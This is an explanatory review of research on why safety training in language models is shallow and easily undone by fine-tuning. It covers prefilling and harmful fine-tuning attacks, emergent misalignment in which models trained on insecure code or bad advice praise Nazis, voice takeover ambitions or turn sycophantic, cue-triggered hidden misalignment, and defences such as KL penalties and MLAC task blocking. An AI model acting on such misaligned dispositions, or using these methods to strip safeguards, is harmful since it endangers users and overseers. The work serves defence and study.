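A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Suppose that $h$ is a harmful answer to a request $x$, and $h_1$ is its first token. The model's probability of giving that answer is

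$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Safety training can make the product tiny by reducing the first factor alone. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the product is 0.0009, and the model almost never gives the harmful answer. Any change that raises the first factor to 0.5 raises the product to 0.45.

The researchers compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions and found that their predictions on harmful answers differed most at the first few tokens. When they made pretrained models without safety training begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Google's Gemma-7B. Conversely, when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model went on to answer harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time.

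Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes a model's predictions fastest for the first few tokens of an answer. At the start of training, a safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, so the loss and the gradient are largest there. In a run with 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

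Shallow training does not fully explain why harmful fine-tuning works so easily. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the Llama model more deeply, using 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary examples to preserve its usefulness. When its answer was started with five harmful tokens, the new model answered harmfully only 2.8 per cent of the time. It also kept more of its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still broke it, although in several cases the rate of harmful answers was lower than the original model's. This is unsurprising, since harmful training examples contain whole answers and so raise the probability of the later tokens too.

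*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of safety training that affects later parts of the answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, and the models better resisted attacks that supply the opening of an answer. These results are good evidence that training on later tokens protects a model whose weights stay fixed, but weaker evidence about how hard that protection is to remove by fine-tuning.

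A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can do better. Qi, Panda and colleagues wrote a training objective that strongly penalises changes to the first five tokens of a response and leaves the rest fairly free. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmfulness rate of 4.6 per cent with this objective and 88.9 per cent with the normal one. Its score on dialogue summaries rose from 25.5 to 50.1, compared with 51.7 under normal fine-tuning. Its score in school mathematics rose from 25.5 to 37.4 per cent, compared with 41.7 under normal fine-tuning, so it kept about three quarters of the gain. Gemma did no worse in mathematics than under normal fine-tuning. This comes close to what developers want, a model that is easy to adapt but hard to make harmful, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can use the normal objective.

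### The pull of the pretraining data

A second explanation is based on the amount of training data. Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models therefore tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs them, and calls this tendency elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller safety data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. As $D_3$ grows, the model gets worse at compressing both older datasets, but its compression of the safety data worsens roughly $|D_1|/|D_2|$ times as fast. If the pretraining set is 100,000 times as large as the safety set, that is about 100,000 times as fast.

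Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker one stretches more. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the smaller safety dataset is the weaker spring.

The theorem has a significant weakness as an account of fine-tuning because it describes a model that learns all three datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice, the fine-tuning data comes last, and recent data can have an influence out of proportion to its size. The proof also assumes that the datasets follow a Pareto distribution, which the researchers list as a limitation.

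In one of two kinds of experiment, pretrained models were fine-tuned and copies were saved at three points. Each later copy was then trained on answers from an earlier one, and each earlier copy on answers from a later one. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, by 0.1 to 30 per cent. The result fits elasticity, but it might also mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

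In the other experiment, which is closer to an attack, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as expected if the models were returning to near their pretrained behaviour. A test with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial decline was also faster in larger models (comparing versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining (comparing versions of TinyLlama, a small model).

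Guo and colleagues got a different result with ordinary data. They trained some copies of their models on 256 extra safety examples and others on 10,000, after which both kinds refused every harmful request in the test. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama copy trained on 256 safety examples gave harmful answers 85.7 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on 10,000 did so 59.6 per cent of the time. The copy with more safety training stayed safer in all four combinations of model and dataset, but 39 times as much safety data gave only modest protection. Perhaps unsafe data and ordinary data undo safety training differently.

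On the elasticity account, a developer can make harmful behaviour hard to reach by fine-tuning only by training on far more data that supports safe behaviour, and the obvious place to add it is pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some support to this, using texts about music and chemistry. The researchers mixed some of the music texts into pretraining, trained on music again afterwards, and then fine-tuned the model on chemistry. Early exposure hardly changed how well the model predicted music texts before the chemistry training, but it improved predictions afterwards. When the total amount of music data was held fixed, moving some of it into pretraining made the model worse at music initially but better at retaining what it had learned. Refusals might not behave in the same way, since an attacker would train against them directly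 instead of on an unrelated subject.

### How an unrelated update can reach safety

Neither explanation makes it obvious why fine-tuning on school mathematics should affect refusals. A model has billions of weights, and only a small set of directions of change seems to matter much for safety. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate that if fine-tuning moved $n$ weights in a random direction, about $d/n$ of the squared length of the movement would lie in the $d$ directions that affect safety. For 1,000 such directions in a model with 7 billion weights, that is one part in 7 million, so random movement would hardly ever damage safety.

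Fine-tuning does not move the weights at random, and Springer and colleagues propose that its path bends toward the sensitive directions. They start from a model that is already as well aligned as its developer wants. Their measure of lost alignment is the fall in the log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers. For small changes $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the loss is approximately

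$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, a table of how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of the model's answers. They then assume three conditions.

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all of the sensitivity in $F$ lies in a few directions, and in those directions it is high.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient of the fine-tuning task starts almost at right angles to the sensitive directions.
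- **Curvature coupling.** As fine-tuning moves the weights, its gradient turns toward the sensitive directions. A number $\gamma$ gives the minimum strength of this turn.

An invented model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how the third condition works. Its fine-tuning loss is $-x - xy$ and its loss of alignment is $4y^2$, so only $y$ affects safety. Both weights start at zero, where the fine-tuning loss slopes only along $x$, so the first step changes neither $y$ nor safety. Once $x$ is above zero, the slope along $y$ is $-x$, and training starts to increase $y$ too. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$, so the loss of alignment is about $t^4$.

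At $t = 0.1$ the loss is about 0.0001, and at $t = 0.2$ it is about 0.0016. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, so training four times as long multiplies it by 256. An evaluator who saw almost no damage after a short run could badly underestimate the damage from a run four times as long.

Springer and colleagues derive the same pattern for the general case, where the loss of alignment grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^2 t^4$. Similarly, in the biological comparison, the off-diagonal entry of $JJ^\top$ that links the new task to refusals begins near zero but grows as $J$ changes with the weights. A defence that steers fine-tuning away from the sensitive directions will therefore stop working unless it keeps recalculating them.

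The law applies only to short runs of idealised training with very small steps, and any initial overlap must be small enough for the bending to overtake it. The proof also leaves an error that can grow as fast as $t^3$. For small $t$, this error may exceed the effect itself, which grows as $t^4$. When $t$ is 0.1, for example, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is only 0.0001. Fourth-power growth therefore follows only where the error is small, as in the example with two weights. The researchers also did not measure $\gamma$ in a real model, because doing so takes too much computation, so their claim that damage is inevitable assumes that the coupling exists.

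They tested other parts of the account in experiments on two small models. They confirmed that a few directions dominate $F$ in both models, and fine-tuned each on several datasets. A judge model scored the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
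| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The researchers also calculated how far each run had moved the weights in the sensitive directions. As the theory predicts, the weights moved further for harmful data and for bad medical advice (narrow data that can make a model misbehave broadly) than for ordinary tasks. But movement matched harm only loosely. Training on mathematics made the Qwen model nearly as harmful as training on openly harmful data did, though it moved the weights much less in those directions, and the relationship was unclear for low-rank adapters. None of the runs tested whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

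Curvature can also do damage without bending the path. In 2026, *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examined this in Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on mixtures with different proportions of new data and pretraining data, and then trained it on pretraining data alone. At each step $\delta$ of this second phase, the loss on the fine-tuning data changes by about

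$$g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of that loss and $H$ its curvature. If the two kinds of training conflict, the first term is positive. Even when it is zero, a step of length 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.5.

The curvature term became more important as the share of new data in the fine-tuning mixture rose. Curvature also increased specifically along the direction in which later training moved the weights. Concentrated fine-tuning in effect left the new behaviour in a narrow valley, and training on pretraining data again could push the model out of it. This is a possible mechanism for elasticity, though the evidence comes from a tiny model and concerns fine-tuned behaviour in general rather than refusals. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) found a related effect in OLMo-2, an open model with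 7 billion weights. When most of the fine-tuning data was mathematics, the loss on general web text was about ten times as sharply curved as the loss on other tasks, which left the model's older abilities easy to disturb.

These results suggest a way to protect refusals from accidental damage. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) approximates forgetting as the squared distance that the weights move, multiplied by the curvature of the loss in that direction. A developer could flatten the loss on refusals in the directions that later fine-tuning will take, but usually doesn't know those directions in advance.

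In a deliberate attack, the gradient of the harmful data points into the sensitive directions from the first step, so the weights move along them in proportion to $t$ and the loss of alignment grows as $t^2$. Early in training, that is much faster than $t^4$. Removing all curvature coupling would therefore make fine-tuning on mathematics safer, but it would not increase the number of steps an attacker needs.

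### Conflict, flatness and easy repair

Another common explanation for accidental damage is gradient conflict, in which some ordinary examples change the weights in ways that make the model less safe. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The model gave harmful answers 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent after training on random examples and 66.7 per cent with a second selection method. Filtering the data reduced the damage in most of their comparisons, but even the best selection left more than half of the answers harmful.

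Their measurements also complicate the geometric account. They are consistent with Springer and colleagues' view that a few directions dominate, since the largest accounted for about half of the measured sensitivity for refusals and about a quarter for science questions. But extra safety training made refusals roughly 100 times less sensitive to weight changes across most of the network, when one might have expected them to be highly sensitive. Sensitivity rose again only after ordinary fine-tuning. In part of the last layer, it rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science questions. Some of the initial low sensitivity may come from the method, which uses gradients on refusals the model had been trained to give. Such gradients shrink as a model learns its examples.

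Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests in place and disrupts the last stage, which turns recognition into refusal. To test this, they copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusing. A high figure is expected, because the model chooses its first token from that state alone. Copying the states of earlier layers restored less, which is stronger evidence that much of the change is late in the network.

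The best evidence for their view is that the refusals were easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero in both model families. After 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting each answer with a short apology, without any training, cut the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, but only from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the one with 256. Someone who has damaged a model by accident can therefore repair it with almost no effort, provided that they test for the damage, but an attacker has no reason to repair it.

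## Narrow training data that produces broadly harmful dispositions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and talk of taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and it is much closer to a harmful disposition than a loss of refusals is.

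### The insecure-code experiment and its controls

Each training example paired an ordinary request for Python code with an answer containing a vulnerability that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. Another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known misalignment rate, 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

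In two controls run by Betley and colleagues, models did not become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Since the insecure code was nearly the same with and without the educational request, the apparent intent behind the answers seemed to matter more than the code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that broad misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model.

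The educational control now looks weaker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the educational data and found significant misalignment when test questions contained cues from the training requests, such as a stated educational purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the educational and insecure datasets. The models trained on educational data gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained on insecure data.

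Nadaf did find a difference at the first training step, which raised the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions by about 7 per cent more on insecure code than on educational code. But the gradient from harmless chat pointed toward misaligned answers slightly more than the gradient from insecure code did, so most of this early increase has little to do with the intent behind the data.

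### Which models and which data

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, and a judge scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version. The open-weight models had two training runs each, with different random seeds.

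| Model | Weights | Gap in alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion (estimate) | 2.38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) and 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) and 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) and 1.00 |
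| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect |

Only two of the 12 open-weight models became misaligned in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights.

Smaller models are susceptible too, but more to bad advice than to insecure code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four kinds of harmful answers. Its rate of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.1 per cent to 4.0 per cent after insecure code, 19.8 after bad medical advice, 25.3 after bad legal advice and 26.3 after bad security advice. Schreiber and Goldstein also found misalignment in all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice, although their test sentences overlap with that subject.

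Format accounts for part of the difference between code and advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code format produced about half as much misalignment on average. They also measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of $-0.73$ across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so closeness is a weaker predictor for any single prompt. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* similarly reports more misalignment when training and test prompts share an underlying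 structure.

The harm also takes different forms. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and reports that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly on individual behaviours. An evaluator who tracks only the overall rate could therefore miss a large change in one behaviour.

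### The general solution and the narrow one

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice usually becomes harmful more broadly, even though it could fit the data by giving bad advice about medicine and behaving normally elsewhere. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026).

They could get a narrow solution by adding a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of the original. They then compared the narrow and general solutions on efficiency and stability. Kaczér and colleagues report that the general solution was more efficient, meaning that it needed a smaller change in the weights. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, it also consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow data. The general solution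 was also more stable. When the penalty was removed from the narrow solution, a little more training was enough for the misalignment to spread.

Efficiency matters because it affects how far gradient descent moves toward each solution. Suppose the general and narrow solutions lie in perpendicular directions, and lowering the loss by a given amount takes a weight change of length 1 in the general direction but length 2 in the narrow one. The loss then slopes twice as steeply in the general direction, so gradient descent at first moves twice as far that way and gets four times as much improvement from it as from the narrow direction.

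In evolutionary terms, the KL penalty acts like stabilising selection on all behaviour outside medicine, so how easily the model learns the narrow solution corresponds to conditional evolvability.

Changing the learning rate during training doesn't seem to prevent narrow training data from causing broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that fitted the data equally well and was meaningfully better aligned in general. The researchers tested only one model and one dataset, and they note that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

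This is the most direct evidence available on which direction is easy to reach. It suggests that a model learning one kind of harm will tend to become harmful more generally. But both solutions are harmful, so it does not establish that a harmful disposition is easier to reach than a legitimate skill. That would require comparing harmful training with wanted training.

### Features and directions inside the model

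Learning the general solution may require only a small change to the model, because pretraining has already built most of that solution. Wang and colleagues looked for it in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in misaligned models and tested the effect of strengthening each one.

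The most influential feature was named the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

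Nadaf found similar evidence in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers with the speaker described as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences shared a small set of directions across four unrelated subjects.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero (removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent). Adding these directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers. Nadaf also stopped the weight updates from moving along these directions, but this left misalignment almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent against 26.7 without the restriction. Blocking a direction in the weight updates may therefore fail as a defence even when removing it from the activations works.

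The successful intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. The task was to give reckless advice, which may be part of the same harmful disposition, so we can't tell from this result whether the model could still have learned a legitimate task.

Li and colleagues dispute that there is one general misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was $-0.04$ between medical advice and insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, misalignment rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. They also found that prompting a model to be evil produced a different pattern of harm than fine-tuning did, because the harm no longer depended consistently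 on distance from the training data.

These findings are compatible if pretraining gives the model a common set of harmful characters and different datasets elicit them in different ways. That would be discouraging for a developer who wants to make harmful dispositions hard to reach, because blocking the direction that one dataset uses might leave other directions available.

### Diluting and reversing the effect

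Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data can seem to reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure examples. After fine-tuning on about 120 secure examples, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5 per cent after fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice. But in a broader test, some harmful behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

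Mixing in good data from the start also helps. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, misalignment appeared only once bad data made up 25 per cent of the health examples or 75 per cent of the code examples. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models trained on bad advice became significantly misaligned.

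Two studies from 2026 suggest that such repairs may be incomplete. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

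Dubiński and colleagues found that good data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful chat, then tested it on the usual questions. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. But when asked to format its answers as Python strings, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. Cues like this format could also bring back misalignment in models fine-tuned on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code.

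### Learning the task without the disposition

The simplest precaution against side effects from fine-tuning is to stop early. In five of the seven insecure-code runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, a copy of the model saved earlier in training had learned at least 90 per cent of the task without becoming significantly misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40. With reckless medical advice, however, misalignment appeared when models had learned an average of 39 per cent of the task, and stopping early never kept a model aligned while preserving 90 per cent of the task.

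Kaczér and colleagues compared methods that leave the length of training alone.

- **KL penalty.** This penalises any drift from the original model's predictions on the training data.
- **Persona vector.** During training, this adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations, so that the weights have less reason to learn it. The developer removes the direction afterwards.
- **Inoculation prompt.** This tells the model to be evil during training, so that harmful answers are just obedience to the prompt.
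- **Selected good data.** This adds 5 per cent of harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than an aligned model does.

Each result in the table comes from a single training run. The arithmetic task swaps the meanings of the symbols for the basic operations, so the model has to depart from what it learned in pretraining.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions, after medical data | Bad advice on medical questions, after medical data | Accuracy on redefined arithmetic |
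|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% | 39.2% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Selected good data | 1.5% | 52.4% | 38.5% |

The middle column measures a harmful skill, but here it tests whether the model can still learn what the data teaches. The KL penalty weakened that learning and completely blocked the redefined arithmetic, though it did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a more realistic task. The persona vector did not harm the arithmetic, but it failed badly with reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of example answers. A model that normally improves from 66 to 91 per cent on school mathematics stayed at 66 or fell to 38, depending on the strength of the vector.

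Selected good data performed best, but these rates may miss misalignment that appears only with a particular cue. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts resembling the inoculation prompt, and even some with the opposite meaning, could trigger such misalignment.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven methods on a similar problem, using about 300 examples of good behaviour to protect Qwen3-8B while it learned from harmful medical advice. Mixing in those examples did not improve general alignment, and giving them more weight improved it but made the model learn the task less well. The KL penalty was among the best methods, although none avoided the trade-off between alignment and task performance. Azarbal and colleagues applied the penalty to the separate good examples, whereas Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training data itself, where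 it directly opposes learning anything new. The selected data that worked for Kaczér and colleagues also contained only about 270 examples, so which good examples a developer uses may matter more than how many.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on a desirable task, finding greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct. The model improved at mathematics but also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine.

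To prevent this, the researchers used examples in which an assistant corrects users about capital cities. Removing the part of each training step that lay along the gradient of these examples gave the best trade-off, but results varied widely across six runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain. The experiment is still a closer test of directional adaptation than the medical experiments, because it pairs a wanted skill with an unwanted disposition.

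A penalty can also target a single trait. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect, in which a model picks up another model's hidden traits by training on number sequences the other model wrote. They measured drift along the trait's direction and penalised it only outside set limits. This cut malicious answers from 29.6 to 6.5 per cent with little loss of accuracy on the number task. But the developer has to know the trait's direction in advance, and the results from Li and colleagues suggest that a direction found with one dataset may not work for another.

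All of these methods act during fine-tuning, so they work only with the cooperation of whoever runs it.

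## Blocking one task in a small language model (MLAC)

Henderson and colleagues tried to build a defence into a model's weights before release. They trained a small model to recognise people's professions from their biographies while making it hard to retrain the model to identify their gender. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), trains the model against a simulated attacker. They presented the work at a workshop in 2022 and published it in 2023.

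### Task blocking

Henderson and colleagues call their aim task blocking. A blocked model should perform about as well as an ordinary pretrained model on desired tasks, but adapting it to a harmful task should take so many resources that an adversary would rather train a new model from scratch. They call such a model self-destructing, though it is meant to lose only its usefulness for the harmful task. Some later designs also try to ruin the model's general abilities.

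Training from scratch also provides the yardstick. Let $A_n(\theta)$ be the best accuracy that an adversary can reach on the harmful task by fine-tuning the weights $\theta$ on $n$ examples, and let $\theta_r$ be random weights. The pretrained model's data advantage is

$$E_n(\theta) = A_n(\theta) - A_n(\theta_r).$$

Suppose that training on 100 examples brings a pretrained model to 75 per cent accuracy and a randomly initialised one to 60 per cent. Pretraining then gives the adversary an advantage of 15 percentage points, and perfect blocking would reduce that advantage to zero or less.

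Let $C_p(\theta)$ be the computation needed to reach accuracy $p$ starting from $\theta$. Pretraining saves the adversary $C_p(\theta_r) - C_p(\theta)$, and a defender also wants to remove this saving. Henderson and colleagues defined both measures but tested only the first.

An attacker can always discard the released weights and train a model from scratch, so no defence can raise the cost of a harmful model above the cost of doing that. Training from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading language model but almost nothing for a small classifier, so a defence on a small classifier may reach this limit and still add very little work for the attacker.

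Task blocking also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and to have examples of it. Henderson and colleagues compare this to red teaming, in which a developer plays the attacker to find and block particular threats. A harmful disposition is harder to specify this way than a single task because it can take many forms.

### Meta-learning

Meta-learning adjusts a model's weights so that the model will do well on a task after some further training, whereas ordinary training adjusts them so that it does well now. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced a widely used version called MAML, which has two nested loops.

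The inner loop starts from the weights $\theta$ and takes one or more gradient steps on some task $i$. With a single step, the new weights are $\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The outer loop then measures the loss at the new weights, but changes the starting weights to reduce it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big).$$

The sum runs over many tasks, so each task serves as a single example does in ordinary training. This produces starting weights from which a few training steps greatly improve performance on a new task of the same kind. Finn and colleagues describe this as training the model to be easy to fine-tune. The resulting model is much like the simulated circuits that evolved under changing goals and could then switch goals with one or two mutations.

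MLAC uses the same method but reverses the sign for the harmful task, so the outer loop searches for starting weights from which fine-tuning on that task makes little progress.

### The inner and outer loops of MLAC

Each round of MLAC training has four steps.

1. The inner loop attaches an output layer for the harmful task to a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy for $K$ steps on harmful examples.
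2. After each of these steps, the algorithm measures the copy's loss on a separate batch of harmful examples.
3. The outer loop changes the original starting weights to increase the average of those $K$ losses and to reduce the original model's loss on the desired task.
4. The outer loop also changes the simulated adversary's initial output layer and learning rate to reduce the harmful losses, so the adversary improves along with the defence.

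The objective is therefore a contest between defender and adversary:

$$\min_{\theta,\, w_d}\; \max_{\phi}\; \Big[ L_d(\theta, w_d) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_h(\theta_k) \Big].$$

Here $L_d$ is the loss on the desired task, and $w_d$ is the output layer for that task. $L_h$ is the loss on the harmful task. $\theta_k$ is all of the copy's weights after $k$ inner steps, and it depends on $\theta$. $\phi$ consists of the adversary's initial output layer and learning rate. Without the $L_d$ term, the defender's easiest solution would be to make the whole network useless.

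Because there are only two possible labels, the defender can also raise the simulated adversary's loss while leaving the information about gender intact. A classifier that is wrong 90 per cent of the time has a very high loss, but swapping its labels makes it right 90 per cent of the time. Henderson and colleagues therefore optimally rescale the adversary's outputs before measuring the loss, which undoes any swap. The defender then gains only by removing information about gender.

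$L_d$ measures how well the model performs the desired task at its starting weights, before any fine-tuning. MLAC therefore rewards a model for already being good at the desired task, but not for being able to learn a new one. Finn and colleagues' objective, MAML, would reward that ability. A developer could combine the two, using MAML for desired tasks and its reverse for harmful ones. Henderson and colleagues left fine-tuning for desired tasks to future work.

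### Why the gradient passes through the inner steps

To update the starting weights, the outer loop must compute how they affect the adversary's loss several steps later. A toy model with two weights shows why the loss before fine-tuning is a poor guide to this effect. The model's prediction is $uv$, the right answer for the harmful task is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-uv)^2$. The weight $u$ represents a feature from pretraining, and $v$ represents the adversary's new output layer, which starts at zero.

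Before fine-tuning, the prediction is zero and the loss is 0.5 for any $u$. The gradient with respect to $u$ is also zero, so a defender looking only at this loss would see no reason to change the feature. After one gradient step on both weights with learning rate $\alpha$, $v$ becomes $\alpha u$ and $u$ is unchanged. The loss is then $\tfrac12(1-\alpha u^2)^2$, which depends strongly on $u$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss changes as follows.

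| Adversary's steps | Loss if $u$ starts at 1 | Loss if $u$ starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.440 |
| 9 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

The two models are indistinguishable before the attack, but the adversary needs two fine-tuning steps to teach one the task and about nine to teach the other.

The gradient of the loss after one step, with respect to the starting value of $u$, is $-2\alpha u(1-\alpha u^2)$. Half of it comes from the direct effect of $u$ on the prediction. The other half comes from the effect of $u$ on how far the adversary's step moves $v$, and the defender gets this half only by differentiating through the step itself. For $K$ steps of plain gradient descent on a fixed loss, the full gradient is

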